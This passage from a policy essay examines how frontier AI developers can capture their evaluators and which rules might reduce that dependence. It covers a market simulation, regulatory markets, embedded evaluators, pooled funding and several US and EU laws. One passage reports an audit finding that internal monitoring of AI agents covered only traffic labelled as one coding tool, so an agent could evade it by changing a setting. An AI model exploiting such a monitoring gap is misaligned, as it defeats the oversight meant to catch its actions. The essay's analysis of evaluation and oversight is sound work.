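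The disagreement shows that a ranking can depend on who does the judging. It doesn't show which judge was biased, because the model trained on Claude's answers may simply have been better. The experiment also used only one pair of AI systems in place of human experts. Still, if real data companies differ in the same way, two competing developers could each get a flattering ranking from their own separate suppliers without anyone acting dishonestly.

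### A simulation of a captured evaluator

Dave and colleagues also used a computer simulation to explore what happens when an evaluator starts making money from developers. The simulated market has six developers, 51 groups of customers, four types of funder, a regulator, a news outlet and one evaluator. Each run lasts 40 rounds, each representing a month. Developers divide their budgets between research, safety and product work, and customers choose a developer based partly on its test scores.

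In the "evaluator capture" version, a developer can pay to submit up to ten entries a round and keep the best score. Paying developers also get early information about how new tests will be scored. Some have extra money from a parent company to spend on entries. The evaluator collects the fees and can receive investment.

Dave and colleagues compared this with an ordinary evaluator in 30 runs where developers and other decision-makers followed fixed rules, and in two more where language models made the decisions for developers, funders and the regulator. The two methods gave different results for market concentration, which the simulation measures as the sum of the squares of the developers' market shares. A value near 0 means many small firms, and 1 means a monopoly.

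| Effect of the captured evaluator | Fixed rules (30 runs) | Language models (2 runs) |
|---|---|---|
| Market concentration | Up 0.041 | Down 0.029 on average |
| Gap between test scores and customer satisfaction | No comparable figure | Up 0.010 on average |
| Average share of budget spent on safety | No comparable figure | Down 0.011 on average |

Neither result on concentration is firmly established. Under the fixed rules, chance alone would produce a difference that large about one time in five. In both language-model runs, test scores drifted further from what customers experienced. One developer, Apex, gained about eight percentage points of market share while spending a smaller part of its budget on safety. Dave and colleagues think it gained because it was well placed to use the extra entries, not because it was safer.

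The simulation is weak evidence about real evaluators. Two runs can suggest the direction of an effect but not its size. The designers chose settings that would make the effect easy to see, including a large advantage from early information and no delay in publishing scores. Letting a developer keep the best of ten noisy scores also raises its score almost by definition. The simulation has only one evaluator and leaves out evaluators' reputations, so it can't show whether a rival would discipline a captured evaluator or give developers another place to seek favourable scores. Dave and colleagues present it as a way to generate hypotheses. The hypothesis most worth testing is that paid testing favours developers who can afford many attempts, whatever their record on safety.

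### Competing private regulators

*Regulatory Markets* (2023), by the legal scholar Gillian Hadfield and Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark, proposes deliberately using competition among private regulators. The government would set the required results, such as a maximum rate of some kind of accident, and license private regulators to achieve them. AI companies would have to hire a licensed regulator but could choose which one.

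Hadfield and Clark argue that governments lack the specialised knowledge to write detailed rules for AI, while self-regulation leaves companies unaccountable to the public. They propose private regulators, which could invest in better methods and would profit if those methods met the government's targets at a lower cost. This has an advantage over voluntary evaluation because a developer could switch regulators but would still need to have one.

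Developers may choose the most lenient private regulator. Hadfield and Clark rely on the government to prevent this by overseeing the regulators and taking away the licences of those that fail. Suppose leniency would win a regulator new business worth 4 a year, and its licence is worth 50. The threat of losing the licence deters leniency if lenient regulators face at least an 8% chance of losing it each year, since 8% of 50 is 4. If the government notices leniency only after a serious accident, and a lenient regulator's clients have one every 50 years on average, the annual chance is about 2%. The government would therefore have to check the regulators' work before an accident happened.

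Gujarat's old audit system also let companies choose among certified private overseers, and it produced false readings. A regulatory market could adopt the changes tested in the trial there. But one of them, random assignment, would stop companies from choosing the regulator with the best methods, which is the kind of competition Hadfield and Clark want to encourage. The government could restore some of that competition by giving more work to regulators whose findings proved accurate.

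The government would also depend on private regulators for information, much as those regulators would depend on developers. It could reduce this dependence by comparing the regulators, as Shleifer proposed for firms. Assigning developers to regulators at random would make the comparison fairer, because no regulator could pick the easiest clients. But there are only a few frontier developers. If each regulator examined one or two of them, its good record might be due more to a careful client than to its own work, and losing a single client could cost it much of its income.

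## Rules that reduce dependence

A firm can influence its overseer by controlling the data, choosing and paying the overseer, working with the same people for years, knowing more than they do, and deciding what they may publish. Each of these needs its own remedy. A rule that deals with only one may achieve little, because the firm can still use the others.

### Rights of access

Operators of American nuclear plants must let inspectors in. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission stations at least two resident inspectors at each plant, according to Charnock and colleagues. A federal rule, 10 C.F.R. § 50.70, requires the operator to give them office space and immediate access equivalent to a regular employee's. Staff may not warn colleagues that an inspector has arrived. Amodei promised embedded evaluators similar access at Anthropic, but a nuclear operator, unlike Anthropic, can't withdraw inspectors'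 access after an unwelcome report.

The EU's AI Act of 2024 gives the European Commission comparable powers over developers of general-purpose models. Article 91 lets the Commission demand documents and information. If these aren't enough, or if it needs to investigate a serious risk, Article 92 lets it evaluate the model itself or appoint independent experts to do so, with access to the source code if necessary. It can fine a developer that refuses up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. In the participation constraint, this fine raises the cost of refusing.

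An overseer with strong powers may still not learn what it needs. The FAA could have refused to certify the 737 MAX, yet it never saw Boeing's ten-second simulator result. An overseer may also have rights over the wrong organisation. When Michigan's state auditor asked the state's benefits agency for data on its unemployment benefits computer system, the agency couldn't supply complete and timely records because it relied on the outside company that had developed the system.

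An independent verification organisation (IVO) is a body that a government licenses or designates to assess AI systems against set criteria. In *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations*, Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues (2026) propose that an IVO record in advance what it wants to find out and which evidence it needs. A company that objected to a request would have to suggest an alternative, and a neutral arbitrator would make a binding decision. If the evidence still didn't arrive, the IVO would report that it couldn't reach a conclusion, so the company couldn't pass by withholding evidence.

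An arbitrator would be useful in Europe, where the rules leave room for argument. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI calls for external evaluators to have "appropriate" access but doesn't specify what this means in practice, as Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026) point out in *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations*.

Access also has drawbacks. Every additional person who sees a developer's training methods could leak them, and the developer's staff have to spend time answering questions. A developer that wants to resist can respond slowly to every request or send more material than a small team can work through.

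### Researchers and whistleblowers

Lawmakers can also protect sources of information that the developer doesn't control. Many developers' terms of service forbid the kind of testing that safety researchers do, such as trying to get around a model's safeguards. Stanford HAI's policy brief *Safeguarding Third-Party AI Research* (2025) examined seven leading developers and found that none offered researchers comprehensive protection. It proposes safe harbours, under which a company promises not to sue or ban people who test its products in good faith. Software companies already make similar promises to researchers who look for security flaws.

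Safe harbours would make developers' work harder in one respect, because an attacker can pose as a researcher. They also apply mainly to products that outsiders can already use. For unreleased models and internal incidents, the only independent source is usually an employee. Bommasani and colleagues therefore recommend protecting whistleblowers as well as creating safe harbours. At Duke Energy, for example, one of the company's own analysts revealed that it had understated its income.

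Illinois has legislated on both confidential reporting and retaliation. Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* reports that the state's new AI law creates reporting channels and protections for employees who raise safety concerns. These duties start in January 2027, a year before the law's audits, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026). The law defines a "covered employee" as someone responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents, so an engineer on another team who happens to find a problem may get less protection. A developer could also limit what whistleblowers know by telling fewer people about each project.

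### Working inside the developer

In September 2026, after Anthropic and OpenAI promised to host embedded evaluators, several organisations published terms for doing this well. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that the problem behind the Hugging Face break-in arose much earlier in development, so tests of finished models could not have caught it. Apollo had an interest in this conclusion because it was preparing to become an embedded evaluator, but METR's three-week test of Anthropic's monitoring supports it. METR found that the monitoring covered only traffic labelled as coming from Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool. An agent could therefore avoid it entirely by changing one setting, and nobody could have discovered this by testing a released model.

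Charnock and colleagues recommend that embedded evaluators be permanent, because developers change their internal systems too often for a yearly visit to give much assurance. The evaluators would publish a detailed report at least quarterly, and the developer would say which recommendations it intended to follow. The evaluators would take serious problems first to a senior employee responsible for safety, then to the board, and in the worst cases to a government body.

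The AI Evaluator Forum asks for many of the same things in its open letter. It wants evaluators to have the same access as senior staff who do comparable risk assessments, to be able to talk to employees one to one, and to be able to reach the board without going through management. The Forum also says that embedding should add to other kinds of outside scrutiny, not replace them.

These terms are much better than those of most earlier assessments, but developers would still adopt them voluntarily. The title of Brookings' *In AI evaluation, access is not evidence* (2026) is a warning that applies to all of them. METR and Redwood's investigation of the Hugging Face break-in shows why. The investigators couldn't query the model involved or directly examine the relevant infrastructure data, and they had to leave much of the analysis to AI agents that were often unreliable. They disclosed these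 limits, but a reader who knew only that outsiders had spent six days at OpenAI would have overestimated what the investigators could establish.

Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) accepts that embedding "may not amount to much" if evaluators lack access or resources, or if their findings have little influence on the developer's decisions. Kalkar and colleagues think that calling evaluators "embedded" makes it seem normal for developers to set the terms, and that evaluators will then ask the questions developers care about.

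Embedding evaluators with a developer is probably the best way to learn how it monitors its own AI agents, but it doesn't change who chooses the evaluators, and it brings them closer to the people they assess. The nuclear precedent is only partly reassuring, because the NRC selects and employs its resident inspectors, which makes them independent. A developer that invites a team of its choice gives evaluators similar on-site access without that independence.

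### Choosing and paying the evaluator

The Gujarat trial provides the strongest evidence for any remedy in this section. Neutral assignment, pooled pay and repeat measurements together made auditors far more truthful. Kalkar and colleagues propose a similar system for AI. Companies would pay compulsory fees into a pooled fund. An administrator independent of both companies and IVOs would choose an evaluator for each job, with help from a committee whose members serve fixed terms and declare their conflicts. IVOs would bid by submitting a plan, and the committee would compare prices only among plans that were good enough. A company could object to an evaluator over a conflict of interest or a lack of relevant skills, but it couldn't choose the replacement. Part of the fund would pay for repeat tests, which neither the companies nor the original evaluator could block.

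Under neutral assignment, the developer would have no say in choosing the next evaluator, so the expected loss from publishing bad news in the candour model would fall from 2.7 to zero. The developer also couldn't try several evaluators and publish the best score.

The precedents that Kalkar and colleagues cite for the fund are less convincing. American public companies pay compulsory fees to the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, but the fees fund the supervision of auditors, and each company still hires its own auditor. Britain's Financial Conduct Authority can order a review of a firm by an outside expert at the firm's expense, but it sometimes lets the firm appoint the expert. Meta put $130 million into a trust for the board that reviews its decisions about users' posts, yet the board still relies on Meta to refill the trust.

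Kalkar and colleagues also cite the fees that drug companies pay the FDA. That example shows how a compulsory fee can go wrong, because the industry bargained for review deadlines in return. AI developers could likewise accept a levy on condition that evaluations never delay a release. To prevent this, a legislature would need to set the fee by formula and keep the evaluators' timetable out of the negotiation.

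A pooled fund has other drawbacks. It needs staff, and its administrator may choose an evaluator that knows less about a model than the developer's choice would. Developers could also still offer evaluators other business, so Kalkar and colleagues would ban IVOs from selling advice to the companies they assess, as American law bans financial auditors from selling some other services to their clients. That rule would cost a large consulting firm much more than it would cost a nonprofit.

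### Rotation and cooling-off periods

Rotation is meant to stop overseers from growing too close to the people they watch. The NRC normally limits a resident inspector to seven years at one plant. Charnock and colleagues suggest that AI evaluators rotate between reviews, or wait a set period before taking a job with a developer they assessed or one of its competitors. Similar rules exist in bank supervision and financial auditing.

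A fixed term also reduces what an evaluator can lose by being candid. In the candour model, an evaluator with only two years left would value future access at 1.71 (0.9 + 0.81) instead of 9. Its expected loss from candour would fall from 2.7 to about 0.5, and the reputation needed to keep it honest would fall from 13.5 to about 2.6.

However, the evidence for rotation alone is weak. Gujarat's old three-year limit on auditing the same plant didn't prevent false readings, and long-serving American electricity commissioners were, if anything, tougher on companies. The benefits of their experience may have outweighed the harm from familiarity. An AI evaluator that rotates out takes its knowledge of the developer's systems with it, so its successor has to start again by asking the developer.

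Charnock and colleagues offer a less demanding alternative for evaluators with few staff, in which coworkers who aren't embedded in the developer regularly review the findings. This keeps the embedded team's knowledge and adds a reviewer with fewer personal ties to the company. It would have little effect if the whole evaluation organisation depended on the same developer for access.

Cooling-off periods bar evaluators from taking jobs at the companies they assess until a set time has passed. Rotation may even make such jobs more attractive to an evaluator whose term is ending. A cooling-off period would have ruled out a move like the one a METR evaluator was discussing with Anthropic during the assessment of the company's research pace. But these rules also make evaluation a less appealing career, in a field where few people have the right skills.

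### Expertise outside the industry

An overseer with its own experts can notice gaps in what a firm sends, and Agrell and Gautier's model gives the overseer a reason to keep those experts even if it rarely uses them. But experts also need authority. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues, 2026) examined places that have no frontier developer of their own, including the EU. Almost none of their evaluation bodies had the power to act on their findings. Outside the EU, no jurisdiction in the sample had a binding rule that developers must have their models evaluated. Even a government institute that understands a model very well may therefore need the developer's permission to see the next one.

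Illinois has the opposite problem. Its new law sends audit reports to the state's emergency management agency and the attorney general, who have legal authority but probably few specialists in frontier AI. They may have to take the auditor's word for most of what they read.

Public expertise is expensive because developers can pay far more than governments. Kalkar and colleagues suggest exempting the body that oversees IVOs from government salary caps. Firms can also hire away people the public has trained. American banking regulators have had this problem for years, as Lucca and colleagues' figures on early departures showed.

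Training more evaluators would help only if somebody checks what they can do. Forensic laboratories sometimes mix test cases into ordinary work without telling the analysts which are tests. Kalkar and colleagues recommend the same for AI. An examiner could train a model to hide a known flaw and see which evaluators report it. This would partly serve the purpose of the repeat measurements in Gujarat, and it would work even where two honest experts might disagree about a real model. The examiner would need to keep the test design from developers, who could otherwise coach a favoured evaluator.

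### Control of what gets published

An evaluator with full access and secure funding still does the public little good if the developer can remove evidence from its report. Charnock and colleagues would limit redactions to narrow categories. Kalkar and colleagues would send different versions of the report to different readers. The company, the body that oversees IVOs, and any regulator or court that needed to act on the report would get the full version. The public would get a statement of what the evaluator tested, the overall result and its limits.

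Tiered reports would answer much of Liam Byrne's complaint about METR's assessment of Anthropic, because somebody in government could check the missing evidence. They cost more to prepare, and each additional reader could leak them. A developer could also keep embarrassing material out of the public version by calling it a trade secret. The public statement that Kalkar and colleagues propose contains less information than some reports METR already publishes, so a legislature that copied the scheme could leave citizens less informed.

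Using several evaluators makes any one report harder to soften. The AI Evaluator Forum's call to publish disagreements also covers those between evaluators and the company's own staff. If two evaluators each have a 60% chance of finding a flaw and work independently, the chance that at least one finds it is 84%. If they share methods and assumptions, the chance stays near 60%. A developer that chose two like-minded evaluators would appear more open without much more risk that a flaw would be found, so an outside body should have a say in the choice.

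Ayres and Braithwaite's *Tripartism* (1991) proposed a more radical check, adding a public-interest group to the relationship between regulator and firm. The group would see everything the regulator sees, take part in negotiations between the two, and have the same power as the regulator to take the firm to court. The regulator could still cooperate with the firm, but would find it hard to concede too much because the group would know about the concession and could act on it.

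The group's access to information probably matters at least as much as its seat, because in the electricity study, consumer offices had a clear effect only when a company had to file its evidence.

An AI version might let a consumer or labour organisation nominate somebody to read the full reports under a duty of confidentiality. Developers would worry about leaks, and a group hostile to AI might block sensible agreements. Developers could also try to win over the group. To guard against this, Ayres and Braithwaite proposed making the group's position contestable, so that a rival could replace it. That would be harder in AI than in most fields, because few such groups could afford staff who understand the evidence.

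### What the laws require

Illinois's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315), signed in July 2026, is the first American law to require regular audits of frontier developers. It applies to companies that train models with more than 10²⁶ computing operations and, together with their affiliates, have annual revenue above $500 million. From 2028, these companies must hire an outside auditor every year. The auditor has a right to all materials "reasonably necessary" for the audit, including unredacted copies of anything the company has published under the law. The company may restrict note-taking and require the auditor to read documents on its premises.

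The company chooses and pays the auditor. Neither may have a financial interest in the other, and the fee can't depend on the result. These protections are useful, but the auditor can still hope to be hired again the next year, as auditors in Gujarat did. The audit provisions don't limit how many years a company may keep the same auditor, so in this respect they are weaker than Gujarat's old rules.

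The auditor also only checks whether the company has complied with the law, which mainly requires it to write a safety framework and follow it. The company decides in that framework which capabilities count as dangerous and what to do about them, so an honest auditor could find full compliance with a weak framework.

After the audit, the company publishes the report with redactions and sends the redacted version to the state. For each redaction, it must say what kind of information it removed and why, as far as it can without revealing the secret. That is more than Anthropic gave Byrne. But the state has no automatic right to the full report, so officials may be unable to judge whether the reasons are good.

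California's SB 813, which the governor approved on 9 September 2026 according to GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), lets organisations apply to the state's Government Operations Agency for designation as IVOs. They must show expertise, independence and documented methods. Kalkar and colleagues stress that the law doesn't require anyone to be evaluated. A companion law, AB 1405, creates a register of AI auditors, with standards for independence, transparency and integrity, according to CIO Dive. Together the laws may help customers tell serious evaluators from poor ones, but they don't give evaluators access to developers that refuse it.

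Connecticut's HB 5222 gives companies a reason to have their AI systems assessed. Its pilot programme lets the Department of Consumer Protection approve up to five independent verification organisations (IVOs), which assess AI systems against standards set by the state. A company that passes can use the result as supporting evidence if somebody sues it. This benefit also gives careless companies more reason to prefer a lenient assessor.

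In Congress, the proposed FRONTIER AI Act would require large developers to be assessed every six months by an IVO licensed by the Department of Commerce. A separate discussion draft, the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act, would protect licensed IVOs from lawsuits except for wilful misconduct. This would stop a developer from suing an evaluator over a harsh report, but it would also protect an evaluator whose carelessness had let a dangerous model through.

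| Law or bill | Is evaluation compulsory? | Who approves evaluators? | Who chooses and pays? | Who lets the evaluator in? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Illinois SB 315 | Yes, every year from 2028 | Nobody in advance; the law sets conditions | The developer | The law gives a right to necessary materials; the developer sets security rules |
| California SB 813 and AB 1405 | No | The Government Operations Agency | Whoever wants the evaluation | The company, by agreement |
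| Connecticut HB 5222 | No | The Department of Consumer Protection | Presumably the company that volunteers | The company, by agreement |
| FRONTIER AI Act (proposed) | Yes, every six months | The Department of Commerce | Kalkar and colleagues mention no rule | Kalkar and colleagues mention no rule |
| EU AI Act, Article 92 | When the Commission decides | The Commission | The Commission | The Commission can demand access and fine a refusal |

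Only the EU's powers take both the choice of evaluator and the decision about access away from the developer. But the Commission is meant to use them only when it sees a need, so developers still select the evaluators for most routine evaluation in Europe. None of the American measures clearly includes the pooled payment and neutral assignment that the Gujarat trial tested.

### Could developers capture the licensing body instead?

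Compulsory evaluation may only move the problem from evaluators to the people who make the rules for them. Developers would have a reason to influence whoever licenses evaluators and to help write any standard that evaluators must follow, and they know more about the subject than anybody else. A developer that succeeded in making the standard easy to pass would no longer need to influence individual evaluators, because even an honest one would be applying an easy test.

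Rating agencies are a discouraging precedent. Kalkar and colleagues note that the government had designated the agencies that gave top ratings to risky mortgage securities. This status made investors more willing to rely on the ratings but did not make the ratings more accurate.

Interested parties are already helping to shape the AI rules. California Office of Senate Floor Analyses' *SB 813* (2026) lists Fathom, an organisation that promotes IVOs, as the source of the California bill. Anthropic has proposed its own bill to Congress. As Kalkar and colleagues describe it, the government would act only if an evaluation found an imminent risk of a catastrophe that could kill at least 50 people or cause $1 billion in damage. They object that such a high threshold ignores more common AI harms. The figures are poor evidence of capture, since the Illinois law already used almost the same ones. The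 requirement that the risk be imminent is more worrying, because an evaluator could rarely prove that it was. Kalkar and colleagues also have an interest in the outcome, since they work for evaluation organisations and the wider remit they favour would create more work for the field.

Their main reply is to divide power. One body would write the standards, another would license IVOs, a third would assign and pay them, and regulators or courts would decide what to do about the findings. But dividing power helps only if a firm has to win over several bodies to get its way. If a firm has an independent 30% chance of influencing each of three bodies, its chance of success is under 3% if it needs all three, but about 66% if it needs only one. A lax standard can be enough for the firm to get its way, so a legislature should let the other bodies compensate for it. For instance, an IVO could report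 a serious danger that the standard didn't cover, and the licensing body could order a second test.

Another reply is that a public body is easier to watch than a private contract. Legislators can question its head, courts can review its decisions, and journalists can ask for its records. By contrast, the public learned the terms of METR's work at Anthropic mainly because the two organisations chose to disclose them. This is a good argument for public licensing, but its strength depends on the details of the law. Illinois, for example, exempts unredacted audit reports from its freedom of information law.

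The licensing body would also have to be severely captured to leave the public worse off than under voluntary access. In Moss and Carpenter's terms, a weakly captured rule still does some good. An Illinois audit by a slightly lenient auditor would reveal more than no audit. The exception is a system that reassures people without examining much, because legislators and customers may then stop asking for anything better.

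The standards will be the hardest part to protect from capture. Without agreed methods, whoever writes the first official test will have a lot of freedom, and most people qualified to help will know the developers well. Kalkar and colleagues would phase in requirements as methods improve and have evaluators say openly when no reliable method exists. This would leave gaps in the early standards but make it harder for a developer to present an untested model as safe.
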